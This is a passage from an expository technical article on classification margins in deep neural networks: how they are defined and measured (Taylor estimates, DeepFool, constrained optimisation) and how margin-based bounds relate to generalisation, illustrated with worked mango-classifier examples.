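# Classification margins as predictors of generalisation, and their reliability under corruption and distribution shift

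## What a classification margin is and what it is meant to predict

A classification margin is the distance between a sample and the nearest point at which a classifier would change its answer. A photograph that the classifier labels "frog" has a small margin if a slight change to the image would switch the label, and a large margin if it would take a big change. The idea is older than deep learning. Support vector machines, the classifiers that made it famous in the 1990s, place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training samples.

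Researchers also use margins to predict how well a trained deep neural network will perform on unseen data. They measure the margins of its training samples and use the average as the predictor. Such a predictor would be valuable because a network's score on its training data is often almost useless for predicting its performance on new data. Mislabelled training data, training samples unlike any others in the set, and test data that differ from the training data might all make the predictor less reliable.

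### Classifiers, logits and the decision boundary

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed set. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of a mango described by its colour, from 0 (dark green) to 1 (dark brown), and its softness, from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy). Each mango is then a point in a square, which a classifier divides into regions, one for each label. Image classifiers do the same in far more dimensions. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. Its images have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

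A neural network arrives at its label by way of scores. Its last layer computes one number per class, the logit, and the class with the highest logit is the answer. (A further step usually turns the logits into probabilities, but it preserves their order.) The decision boundary is the set of points at which the two highest logits are equal. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, write it for one pair of classes at a time:

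$$B_{ij} = \{x \mid f_i(x) = f_j(x)\}$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the logit of class $i$ for the input $x$. With more than two classes, part of this set has no effect on the label: a tie between "deer" and "horse" changes nothing at a point where "frog" outscores both.

### Three quantities with one name

Researchers measure in three different places how close a sample is to a change of label, and they tend to call each result a "margin".

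The output margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. For a sample $x$ whose correct class is $y$,

$$m_{\text{out}}(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x)$$

The classification margin is positive when the network classifies the sample correctly and negative when it does not, and it can be computed exactly from a single run of the network. *Neural Expansion* (2026), a paper on how deep networks generalise, uses this quantity and calls it simply "the margin".

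The input margin is a real distance. It is the length of the smallest change $\delta$ to the input that brings a correctly classified sample to the decision boundary:

$$m_{\text{in}}(x) = \min_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f_y(x+\delta) = \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x+\delta)$$

The double bars stand for Euclidean length, the usual choice, though other measures of length are possible. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* that if every training sample lies at least a distance $\gamma$ from the boundary, no change shorter than $\gamma$ can change the label the network assigns to any of them. Nobody can compute this distance exactly for a deep network of realistic size, so researchers approximate it.

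The hidden margin applies the same idea partway through the network. Let $h$ be the activations of some hidden layer, that is, the list of numbers that the layer passes on for a given sample, and let $g$ be the rest of the network from there to the logits. The hidden margin is then

$$m_{\text{hid}}(h) = \min_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad g_y(h+\delta) = \max_{j \neq y} g_j(h+\delta)$$

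*Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) justifies this by treating the layers before the cut as a feature extractor and the layers after it as a classifier. The paper also points out that hidden margins depend on how the weights are scaled. In a network with the common ReLU activation (which passes positive values through and sets negative ones to zero), multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the hidden margin between the two layers ten times larger. Hidden margins therefore need rescaling before they are compared across networks.

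The shared name causes confusion. Elsayed and colleagues say of output and input margins that "despite similar naming, the two are very different", and Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, complains that researchers use the word for all three, most often for the output margin. In work on support vector machines, "the margin" often means the smallest distance over the whole training set, so it is a property of the classifier, not of any one sample.

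### A worked example

The difference between output and input margins is easiest to see in a linear classifier, whose logits are weighted sums of the inputs plus a constant. Take the mangoes again, with colour $c$, softness $s$, two labels and some invented weights:

$$f_{\text{ripe}} = 2c + 2s + 1 \qquad\qquad f_{\text{unripe}} = -c - 2s + 2.5$$

A ripe mango with $c = 0.5$ and $s = 0.5$ gets a logit of 3 for "ripe" and 1 for "unripe". The classifier labels it correctly, with an output margin of 2.

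The distance to the boundary depends on how fast that lead of 2 shrinks as the mango changes. Subtracting the weights of "unripe" from those of "ripe" gives $(3, 4)$, a vector of length $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$. The lead therefore falls by 5 per unit of distance in the steepest direction, and reaches zero after $2/5 = 0.4$. The nearest point on the boundary is $(0.26, 0.18)$, a greener and much harder mango, for which both logits are 1.88. To find this distance for a linear classifier with any number of classes, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) divides each logit difference by the length of the corresponding weight difference and takes the smallest result.

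$$m_{\text{in}}(x) = \min_{j \neq y} \frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{\lVert w_y - w_j \rVert_2}$$

Doubling all the weights and both constants changes the logits to 6 and 2, so the output margin doubles to 4. The weight difference also doubles, to $(6, 8)$, with length 10, so the distance to the boundary is still $4/10 = 0.4$. The boundary does not move, and no mango in the square changes its label. But the confidence in "ripe" rises from 88 to 98 per cent under the usual conversion of logits to probabilities.

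Something like this may well happen in ordinary training. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50, a fifty-layer image network, on pictures of clothing and kept training it after it classified every training image correctly. A measure built from the size of the weights, and the same measure divided by the margin, then rose under one optimiser and fell under another, while test error stayed on a comparable scale. They suggest that training can keep inflating the logits after there is nothing left to fit. If so, a raw output margin depends partly on how long the network was trained and with which optimiser.

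The output and input margins can also depend on different classes, because the class with the second-highest score need not be the one with the nearest boundary. If we add a third label, "rotten", with the logit $3.2c + 3.6s - 1.4$, to the original classifier, the same mango scores 2 for "rotten". This makes "rotten" the runner-up and cuts the output margin to 1. The input margin stays at 0.4, because the boundary with "unripe" is 0.4 away and the boundary with "rotten" is 0.5 away.

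### Why anyone wants a generalisation measure

A network interpolates its training set when it fits the set with zero or almost zero error. Large networks do this easily, and they do it whether or not they have learned anything of use. The best-known demonstration comes from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, who trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10. A selection of their results, with the difference worked out in the last column, looks like this:

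| Network | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, with random cropping and weight decay | 100.0 | 89.05 | 10.95 |
| Inception, with neither | 100.0 | 85.75 | 14.25 |
| AlexNet, with neither | 100.0 | 76.07 | 23.93 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers, with neither | 100.0 | 52.39 | 47.61 |
| Inception, trained on random labels | 100.0 | 9.78 | 90.22 |

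Inception and AlexNet are designs for image recognition, and random cropping and weight decay are two standard ways of discouraging overfitting. These networks cannot be distinguished by their training accuracy. The last one scored about 10 per cent on new images, the same as guessing among ten classes, so it learned nothing that carries over to them.

The last column is the generalisation gap, which is accuracy on the training data minus accuracy on unseen data. Sterkenburg and colleagues define it as the absolute difference between the error rate on the training sample and the probability of error on a fresh one. Both definitions give a gap of the same size, and in practice researchers estimate performance on fresh data with a test set. Networks that interpolate all have perfect training accuracy, so ranking them by gap is equivalent to ranking them by test accuracy.

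A generalisation measure is a number computed from a trained network and its training data, which researchers use to predict the generalisation gap. Researchers can usually estimate the gap by testing the network on labelled data held back from training, and they should do so when they can. Mouton argues that some applications have too little data to spare, and that a good measure would also help researchers choose between models, serve as an extra term in the training objective, and help explain why some networks generalise and others do not. Explaining generalisation is the most ambitious of these uses, and a measure that only correlates with test accuracy would not achieve it.

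Margins seemed promising early on as predictors of generalisation. Jiang and colleagues plotted the margins of three convolutional networks, all with close to 100 per cent training accuracy on CIFAR-10 and with test accuracies of 55.2, 70.6 and 85.1 per cent. After rescaling, the hidden margins were larger in the best network than in the worst, while the input margins were slightly smaller. Three networks are weak evidence, and the worst had been trained on data with 20 per cent of the labels corrupted, but the example shows that hidden and input margins can give opposite predictions about which network generalises better.

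Paiton and colleagues measured the distance from 100 CIFAR-10 test images to the decision boundary and found that it depended much more on the training method than on the network's design or test accuracy. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, moved the boundary farther from the images. A large input margin may therefore result from the training method, regardless of the network's accuracy on ordinary test images.

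### From many margins to one number

A network trained on 50,000 images has 50,000 input margins, which must be reduced to one number to rank it against other networks. Support vector machines use the smallest margin. Jiang and colleagues reject that choice for deep networks as brittle and sensitive to outliers. For example, if 9,999 samples have a margin of 1 and one has a margin of 0.01, that one sample lowers the minimum from 1 to 0.01 but lowers the mean only to 0.9999.

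*Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) gives some direct support for averaging margins. The experiment used 100 convolutional networks with different starting weights, chosen to produce different test errors on a set of 10,000 images. When each network's normalised margins were plotted from smallest to largest, the area under the curve predicted which networks generalised better. This area is in effect the sum of the margins, so dividing it by the number of samples gives the mean.

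*The Missing Margin* (Theunissen, Mouton and Davel, 2023) reports that margins are now usually averaged over the training set or a random part of it. It cites the intuition that a sample with a larger margin can vary more, for instance through noise, and still receive the right label. Researchers commonly leave out misclassified samples. Jiang and colleagues instead describe the margins at each layer with five statistics, including the median and the quartiles. A mean is simpler, but it can hide a group of samples whose margins behave very differently from the rest.

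### Four things that "corruption" can mean

Statisticians define the generalisation gap on the assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. Real data break this assumption or are faulty in other ways. The words "noise" and "corruption" cover several such cases, two of which concern the training set.

Label corruption gives a training sample a wrong label and leaves the input unchanged. Elsayed and colleagues give the example of a handwritten "1" labelled "6". Such errors are common in large datasets. Input corruption keeps the label and replaces the input with random noise. Theunissen and colleagues draw each new pixel value from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the original image, so a photograph of a frog becomes static that is still labelled "frog". Networks can fit these noise images too. Zhang and colleagues found that training error started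 to fall sooner on noise images than on real images with random labels, perhaps because noise images lie farther apart.

The other two cases arise after training. In test-time corruption, something degrades the test input but leaves its true label unchanged, as when a shaky camera blurs the photograph of the frog. In distribution shift, the new data come from a different source, as when a network that learned from photographs has to classify a pencil drawing of a frog. Strictly speaking, blur is also a distribution shift, but it is worth treating separately because each blurred picture, unlike a drawing, has a clean original, and an experimenter can increase the blur step by step and watch accuracy fall.

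The term "out-of-distribution" does not reliably separate these cases. It normally describes data that a model receives after training, but Theunissen and colleagues also apply it to noise images in their training set. The difference matters for margins because wrong labels and noise images in the training set can change the network, and therefore every margin measured on it. Blurring the test images changes neither the network nor its training data, so the average training margin stays the same however severe the blur. It therefore cannot show that the test images have become harder, though it might still indicate which of two networks will handle them better.

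## How the distance to the decision boundary is measured

For a linear classifier, one division gives the exact distance from a sample to the decision boundary. For a deep network, the distance has to be found by a search, and computationally practical searches make errors that can change the conclusion of an experiment. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a network on altered images and tracked how far its boundary lay from the test images. A fast one-step method overestimated the gain in distance and missed a loss that their own method detected after the first round of retraining.

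### The exact problem

Take a correctly classified sample $x$ with label $y$, and one rival class $j$ at a time. The task is to find the shortest change to the input that produces a tie between the two logits:

$$d_j(x) = \min_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f_y(x+\delta) = f_j(x+\delta)$$

The input margin is the smallest of these distances over all the rivals, so a CIFAR-10 image needs nine searches, one for each rival. A tie between the correct class and a rival has no effect on the label if a third class outscores both. Taking the smallest distance excludes such ties, because the third class must tie with the correct class at a closer point on the straight line from the sample to the original tie.

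Each search is hard because the boundary of a deep network is curved, and no general formula gives the distance from a point to a curved surface. An algorithm that starts at the sample can find a nearby part of the boundary, but another part may lie closer in a direction it never tried. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) examined the shape of the boundary in a twelve-layer network that separates ships from planes. They drew straight lines between pairs of test images that the network correctly labelled "ship", and 11 per cent of these lines left the "ship" region. Only a few lines between images crossed the boundary several times.

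A search that ends at a point on the boundary can overestimate the margin but cannot underestimate it, since the nearest boundary point is at most as far away as the one found. A method that extrapolates from the sample without finding a boundary point can err in either direction.

### The Taylor estimate

The cheapest method treats the network as if it were linear. Elsayed and colleagues replace each logit by its first-order Taylor expansion at the sample, which is its current value plus its current slope times the distance moved. The slope is the gradient, a list with one rate of change for each input value (3,072 of them for a CIFAR-10 image). With this replacement the search has an exact solution, which has the same form as the formula for a linear classifier:

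$$\hat{d}_j(x) = \frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{\lVert \nabla f_y(x) - \nabla f_j(x) \rVert_2}$$

To compute the distance, one runs the network forward to get the logits, runs it backward to get the gradient of the difference between two logits, and divides the size of that difference by the length of the gradient. Elsayed and colleagues add a small constant, such as $10^{-6}$, to the denominator to avoid numerical problems where the gradient is close to zero. The formula also works for other measures of length if the denominator changes to match. For example, if the distance is measured by the largest change to any single pixel value, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

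Jiang and colleagues reduce the computation further by considering only the class with the second-highest logit. On CIFAR-10, this requires one backward run instead of nine. But the boundary with that class may not be the nearest, as in the "rotten" mango example, so the shortcut can overestimate the distance, in addition to any error from the linear approximation.

### An example with a curved boundary

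Suppose a different mango classifier has a curved boundary, with these logits for colour $c$ and softness $s$:

$$f_{\text{ripe}} = c^2 + s^2 \qquad\qquad f_{\text{unripe}} = 0.25$$

The logits are equal on an arc of radius 0.5 around the corner of the square where mangoes are dark green and rock hard. The classifier labels mangoes inside the arc as unripe and those outside it as ripe.

A ripe mango with $c = 0.6$ and $s = 0.8$ lies at a distance of 1 from the corner, so its true margin is 0.5. The lead of "ripe" over "unripe" is $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. The gradient of the lead is $(2c, 2s) = (1.2, 1.6)$, which has length 2, so the Taylor estimate is $0.75/2 = 0.375$, a quarter less than the true margin.

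An unripe mango with $c = 0.12$ and $s = 0.16$ lies at a distance of 0.2 from the corner, so its true margin is 0.3. "Unripe" leads by $0.25 - 0.04 = 0.21$ and the gradient has length 0.4, so the estimate is $0.21 / 0.4 = 0.525$, which is 75 per cent too large.

Whether the estimated distance is too short or too long depends on how the slope changes between the starting point and the boundary. For the ripe mango, the slope falls from 2 at the start to 1 at the boundary, so the boundary is farther away than estimated. For the unripe mango, the slope rises from 0.4 to 1, so the boundary is closer than estimated.

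Two networks with identical boundaries can also have different Taylor margins. If the logits were $(c^2+s^2)^2$ and 0.0625, the boundary would be the same arc and every mango would keep its label, but the ripe mango's Taylor margin would fall from 0.375 to 0.23.

### DeepFool

DeepFool, the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, repeats the Taylor estimate and moves the sample each time. It computes the estimate for every rival class and picks the class $l$ with the smallest one. It then takes the step that would reach the boundary with that class if the network were linear:

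$$\delta = -\frac{f_y(x) - f_l(x)}{\lVert v_l \rVert_2^2}\, v_l \qquad \text{where} \quad v_l = \nabla f_y(x) - \nabla f_l(x)$$

From the new point it computes everything again, and it stops when the label changes. The steps often converge to a point exactly on the boundary, so the algorithm multiplies the total change by 1.02 to push the sample across. For the ripe mango the first three steps look like this:

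| Step | Distance from the corner | Lead of "ripe" | Length of gradient | Length of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0000 | 0.7500 | 2.000 | 0.3750 |
| 2 | 0.6250 | 0.1406 | 1.250 | 0.1125 |
| 3 | 0.5125 | 0.0127 | 1.025 | 0.0123 |

The steps add up to 0.4998, almost exactly the true margin of 0.5. In real networks DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. On a 2015 laptop it took between 0.05 and 1.1 seconds per image for small networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. An older optimisation-based method took more than 50 seconds for the slowest of these networks and found slightly longer distances.

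DeepFool is greedy. Each step follows whatever looks best at the current point, so the algorithm may not end at the nearest part of the boundary. It can also overshoot. The first step from the unripe mango has length 0.525 and lands well inside the "ripe" region. The label has changed, so the algorithm stops and returns a distance of at least 0.525, when the true distance is 0.3.

Mouton modified the algorithm to measure margins more accurately. The modified version can step back after crossing the boundary, which would reduce the unripe mango's distance to 0.3. It also keeps every pixel within its permitted range and can move by a fraction of each full step. With smaller steps, it found nearer boundary points but took longer.

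### Constrained optimisation

Theunissen, Mouton and Davel wanted the most precise distances available for their study of corrupted training data, so they gave the exact problem to a general-purpose solver. The solver has to make the distance small and the two logits equal at the same time. The augmented Lagrangian method combines these two aims in one function. Writing $e(\hat{x}) = f_y(\hat{x}) - f_j(\hat{x})$ for the remaining difference between the logits at a candidate point $\hat{x}$, the function is

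$$L(\hat{x}) = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, e(\hat{x}) + \frac{\rho}{2}\, e(\hat{x})^2$$

The solver finds the $\hat{x}$ that minimises $L$ for fixed values of $\lambda$ and $\rho$. It then adds $\rho\, e(\hat{x})$ to $\lambda$, which increases the penalty on the remaining difference, and minimises again. If the difference shrinks too slowly, it also raises $\rho$. An exact tie is practically impossible to reach, so Theunissen and colleagues accept a point when the two logits differ by no more than 0.001.

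Measuring these distances can take a lot of computation. With 10,000 training samples and nine rival classes per sample, a set of 99 networks required 8.91 million separate searches, which the researchers spread over 240 processor cores in ten servers. Small models need much less computation. *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (2020) reports less than a second per boundary point on a 2017 laptop for its examples.

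A solver can still return a boundary point that is the nearest only within its own neighbourhood. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary checked for this by running several solvers on the same images. The results almost always agreed, and in fewer than 5 per cent of cases one family of solvers found a closer point than the others. This agreement is evidence that the solvers usually found the nearest point, but it does not prove that no nearer one exists. The researchers' task was also unusually easy, because they had reduced each image to 200 numbers before training.

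Solvers also have difficulty when the gradient is almost zero or extremely large, because it then gives them little guidance. To address this, *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* (2019) describes an algorithm that first alters the network so that the sample lies exactly on the boundary. It then restores the original network in small stages, starting each search from the closest boundary point found in the previous stage.

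Mouton compared constrained optimisation with the modified DeepFool on ten networks, using 500 training samples for each. DeepFool found shorter distances whenever it took less than full steps. Both methods end at points very close to the boundary, so the shorter distance is the more accurate estimate of the margin, and constrained optimisation had overestimated the margins of these networks.

### Searches along a line

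A line search fixes a direction and looks for the boundary only along that line. It starts with two points with different predicted labels, tests the point halfway between them, and keeps the half whose endpoints have different labels. Twenty halvings locate a crossing to within a millionth of the original length. Each halving takes one forward pass through the network, and the method needs no gradients.

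The difficulty is choosing the direction in which to measure. Some researchers average the distances along a few random directions, which gives a poor estimate of the margin, the shortest distance to the boundary, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost certain to be nearly parallel to the boundary. If the boundary is flat and a line makes an angle $\theta$ with the shortest path, the distance along the line is the margin divided by $\cos\theta$. For random directions in 3,072 dimensions, $|\cos\theta|$ is typically around $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 1/55, so the distance along the line is about 55 times the margin. Half of all directions lead away from the boundary. The average may still indicate how much room surrounds a sample.

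Other researchers search along the line between two training samples of different classes. If the network classifies both correctly, this line must cross the boundary at least once. But the shortest path to the boundary need not lie along this line, and Theunissen and colleagues consider the measured distance unlikely to be near the true minimum. If the line crosses the boundary several times, the halving procedure may also find a crossing other than the first.

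The direction of the gradient difference is a much better choice, and the Taylor estimate already computes it. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary searched along it and obtained distances that averaged 1.06 times those found by their solver. But for 7 per cent of the images, the line left the range of valid pixel values before it reached the boundary.

### How large the errors are

On the same network, the Taylor estimate itself was about half the solver's distance for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and it was sometimes too small by a factor of 20 or more for images farther away. Most of this error must come from assuming that the slope stays constant along the line, since a search in the same direction was only 6 per cent off on average. The angle between that direction and the shortest path tended to grow with distance, but a small angle adds little to the path's length. If the boundary is flat,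 an error of 19 degrees lengthens the path by only 6 per cent.

A broader comparison in Mouton's thesis partly contradicts these findings. It covers ten convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ten trained on CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes. For 500 training samples per network, Mouton compared the Taylor estimate with the most accurate setting of the modified DeepFool, which took quarter steps and ran for 100 iterations.

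In input space, the average Taylor margin was too large for all ten CIFAR-10 networks and slightly above or below the DeepFool margin for the CINIC-10 networks. At the first hidden layer, the estimate was sometimes far too large and sometimes far too small for the CIFAR-10 networks, and slightly but consistently too small for the CINIC-10 networks. In every case it was accurate for samples very near the boundary and less reliable for those farther away.

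In both studies the Taylor estimate gets worse with distance, but the direction of the error differs. The curved example shows that both directions are possible. The networks also differed in many ways. For example, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used a fully connected network with a smooth activation function and compressed inputs. No single correction factor would fix the estimate for both kinds of network.

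The Taylor estimate's error makes it a doubtful measure of the margin for a single image, but it may be adequate for comparing averages over thousands of images. When Mouton used it to remeasure the networks from the corruption study, the average input margins were slightly smaller on MNIST and slightly larger on CIFAR-10 than with constrained optimisation, but the trends were the same. More accurate distances also did little to improve predictions of which networks generalise better.

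### Why hidden margins need normalising

The same methods work at a hidden layer if the search changes the activations $h$ instead of the input. This can take much more computation, because the largest convolutional layers in Mouton's collection of networks produce about 512,000 numbers per image. Measuring 5,000 samples for each of 550 networks, at the input and at one hidden layer, took about 14 days on one graphics processor, about ten of them for the hidden layer. Most researchers therefore use the Taylor estimate for hidden margins.

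Even exact hidden margins would not be comparable between networks, because of the rescaling problem that Jiang and colleagues point out. Scaling one ReLU layer up by ten and the next down by ten makes the activations between them ten times larger, so a one-unit change in those activations affects the logits a tenth as much. The hidden margin therefore grows tenfold even though the input margin stays the same.

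Jiang and colleagues correct for this by dividing the margin by the spread of the activations. They compute the variance of each activation over the training samples, add up these variances, and take the square root:

$$\hat{m}_{\text{hid}}(h) = \frac{m_{\text{hid}}(h)}{\sqrt{\nu}} \qquad \text{where} \quad \nu = \sum_i \operatorname{Var}(h_i)$$

They call $\nu$ the total variation, though later papers mostly call it the total variance. In the example, each variance grows by a factor of 100, so $\sqrt{\nu}$ grows by a factor of 10, which cancels the change in the margin.

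The cancellation works only when every unit in the layer is rescaled by the same factor. In a ReLU network, we can also rescale a single unit and compensate in its outgoing weights. For example, a layer might have two units, each with variance 1 and equal influence on the lead. Multiplying one unit's activation by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves every prediction unchanged, but it cuts the normalised Taylor margin to about a fifth of its original value.

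Chuang, Mroueh and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport*, use a different measure of spread, the k-variance. They draw two separate random groups, $S$ and $\tilde{S}$, of $k$ samples each from one class $c$. They then pair each sample in one group with a sample in the other so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. This smallest average is the Wasserstein-1 distance $W_1$ between the groups, and the k-variance is its expected value over random draws:

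$$\operatorname{Var}_k(c) = \mathbb{E}_{S, \tilde{S}} \left[ W_1(S, \tilde{S}) \right] \qquad\quad W_1(S, \tilde{S}) = \min_{\pi} \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert h_i - \tilde{h}_{\pi(i)} \rVert_2$$

Here $h_i$ and $\tilde{h}_i$ are the activations of the samples in the two groups, and $\pi$ is a way of pairing them.

Unlike the total variance, this measure takes account of clusters. If a class's activations are a single number, 0 for half the samples and 10 for the rest, the standard deviation is 5 however many samples we draw. With $k = 1$ the k-variance is also 5, because the two samples differ by 10 half the time. With $k = 100$, nearly every sample can be paired with one of the same value, and the k-variance falls to about 0.56. A class that forms several tight clusters therefore counts as compact, even if the clusters are far apart.

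The normalised hidden margin divides the Taylor margin by the average k-variance of the classes, where $p_c$ is the share of samples in class $c$:

$$\frac{\hat{d}(h)}{\sum_c p_c \operatorname{Var}_k(c)}$$

Chuang and colleagues also define a version for the output margin:

$$\frac{m_{\text{out}}(x)}{\sum_c p_c\, L_c \operatorname{Var}_k(c)}$$

The factor $L_c$ estimates the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the output margin can change as the activations change. Computing this constant exactly is infeasible for large networks, so the estimate is the largest gradient norm among the training samples of the class, which can miss steeper places elsewhere. The factor also corrects for inflated logits, since doubling all the logits doubles both $m_{\text{out}}$ and $L_c$. The hidden version needs no such factor because the Taylor margin is already divided by the gradient, and its own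 Lipschitz constant is close to 1 almost everywhere in a ReLU network.

In practice, Chuang and colleagues split the available samples of each class into two halves and pair them once. They use random subsets with an average of 200 images per class and take the mean result over four subsets. Their measure predicted generalisation only slightly better than total variance did, and not in every test.

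Normalising can also make margins appear to change with network width. Mouton measured hidden margins in networks with a single hidden layer of 100 to 10,000 units, trained on MNIST. Wider networks had larger input margins and classified new digits better, but their hidden margins were smaller when divided by the square root of the total variance. Without this normalisation, the hidden margins stayed roughly constant beyond a certain width. Mouton suspects that the normalisation caused the decline. If so, a ranking of networks of different widths by this measure partly reflects their width.

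## Why larger margins should mean lower test error, and where the theory stops

Doubling the mango classifier's weights increased its output margins without changing any predictions. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound on test error therefore cannot be valid if it uses the raw margin. Scaling up the weights could make such a bound arbitrarily small. A valid bound has to compare the margin with the size of the weights.

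### The spectrally normalised margin bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound of this kind. For a network trained on $n$ samples, it is

$$\Pr[\text{error}] \;\le\; \hat{R}_\gamma + \tilde{O}\left( \frac{\lVert X \rVert_2\, R}{\gamma\, n} \ln W + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} \right)$$

The left side is the probability that the network misclassifies a new sample. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random draw of the training set, the inequality holds simultaneously for every network and every positive threshold $\gamma$. $\tilde{O}$ omits constant factors and some logarithms.

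The term $\hat{R}_\gamma$ is at most the share of training samples whose output margin is $\gamma$ or less. This share includes every misclassified sample, as well as samples that the network classifies correctly but with a margin of at most $\gamma$.

$R$ is the spectral complexity, which measures how strongly the network can react to a change in its input. For $L$ layers with weight matrices $A_1, \dots, A_L$, it is

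$$R = \left( \prod_{i=1}^{L} \rho_i \lVert A_i \rVert_\sigma \right) \left( \sum_{i=1}^{L} \frac{\lVert A_i^\top - M_i^\top \rVert_{2,1}^{2/3}}{\lVert A_i \rVert_\sigma^{2/3}} \right)^{3/2}$$

The spectral norm $\lVert A_i \rVert_\sigma$ is the largest factor by which layer $i$ can stretch a vector, and $\rho_i$ is the steepest slope of the activation function, which is 1 for ReLU. If each of five ReLU layers can stretch a vector by a factor of at most 2, the whole network can stretch a change in the input by a factor of at most $2^5 = 32$.

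The second bracket is a correction factor. The researcher fixes the reference matrix $M_i$ in advance, usually at zero. The norm in the numerator adds up the lengths of the units' weight vectors. When $M_i$ is zero, a layer that passes on 100 numbers unchanged has a ratio of 100, while a layer in which only one unit has non-zero weights has a ratio of 1.

$W$ is the width of the widest layer (counting the input), and $\lVert X \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the training inputs' squared lengths. If every input has length $B$, this norm is $B\sqrt{n}$, and the main term becomes $BR/(\gamma\sqrt{n})$ times the logarithm. Four times as many samples would then halve the main term if the weights and margins stayed the same.

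Scaling up the weights does not improve this bound. If the last layer's weights grow tenfold, the margins and the product of norms do too, so the bound at threshold $10\gamma$ equals the old bound at $\gamma$.

The product of norms also links output margins to input margins. Moving the input by one unit changes the lead of the correct class by at most twice the product, so a sample with an output margin of 16 in the five-layer network has an input margin of at least $16/64 = 0.25$. The true distance may be far larger, because the product assumes that every layer stretches the change as much as it can. The theorem covers output margins relative to the weights and gives no guarantee for the average input margin that researchers measure by searching for the boundary.

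### What happens when the threshold doubles

Raising $\gamma$ shrinks the complexity term but counts more training samples as too close to the boundary. The following example illustrates this trade-off with invented numbers for a network trained on 50,000 samples. The complexity term is $0.4/\gamma$, and the last term is about 0.01, with $\delta = 0.01$ and no constant factor.

| Threshold $\gamma$ | Share of samples at or below it | Complexity term | Last term | Bound on test error |
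|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.61 |

Doubling the threshold from 1 to 2 lowers the bound, because the complexity term falls by 0.20 and the share rises by only 0.03. Doubling it again to 4 raises the bound. Since the theorem holds for every threshold at once, we can look at the margins before choosing the threshold that gives the lowest bound, here about 2. A second network with the same complexity and larger margins would have smaller shares in the second column, and therefore a lower bound.

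The threshold $\gamma$ is in the denominator because of how Bartlett and colleagues count errors in the proof. A sample's loss is 1 if its margin is zero or negative, 0 if its margin is at least $\gamma$, and falls linearly in between. When $\gamma$ is large, the loss changes slowly with the margin, so two networks with slightly different logits have almost the same loss on every sample. A smaller set of representative networks is then enough to approximate all the others. With fewer effectively different networks to choose from, one is less likely to fit the training data by luck.

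The researchers also compared margins across datasets, using AlexNet without any regularisation. The raw output margins looked similar for CIFAR-10 with true and random labels. After they divided by the complexity, the margins were clearly smaller for random labels. The margins for MNIST, an easier dataset, were much larger than those for CIFAR-10. These comparisons support the normalisation, but they involve large differences in difficulty, which makes them an easier test than ranking networks trained on the same data.

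### The smallest margin and the whole distribution

A bound based on the smallest margin is a special case of the theorem. If we set $\gamma$ just below the smallest margin, $\hat{R}_\gamma$ is zero and only the other terms remain. This choice often gives a poor bound. Suppose one of the 50,000 samples has a margin of 0.01 and all the others have margins above 2. With the complexity term from the table, a threshold just below 0.01 gives a bound of about 40, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. A threshold of 2 gives a bound of about 0.21, of which the small-margin sample contributes only 0.00002.

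Researchers had already argued about this in work on boosting, a method that combines many simple rules into one classifier by weighted voting. Each training round adds a rule and makes the classifier more complex, but the gap between its training and test error often stays stable. In the late 1990s, Robert Schapire and colleagues attributed this stability to the margins of the votes, which can keep growing after the training error has reached zero.

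Leo Breiman challenged the margin explanation in 1999 with arc-gv, an algorithm designed to maximise the smallest margin. It achieved larger margins than AdaBoost, the standard boosting algorithm, but made more errors on test data. Lev Reyzin and Schapire repeated the comparison in 2006 and found that arc-gv had been combining deeper decision trees than AdaBoost had, and deeper trees are more complex rules. When they limited both algorithms to trees with a single question, arc-gv still had the larger minimum margin, but its margins were smaller overall than AdaBoost's.

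Breiman's result is therefore compatible with margin theory, but it shows that a larger margin is no advantage if the classifier has become more complex to achieve it. It also counts against using the minimum margin alone. The theorem's bound depends on how many margins lie below each threshold, so two networks with the same mean margin can have different bounds.

### Why training keeps raising the margin

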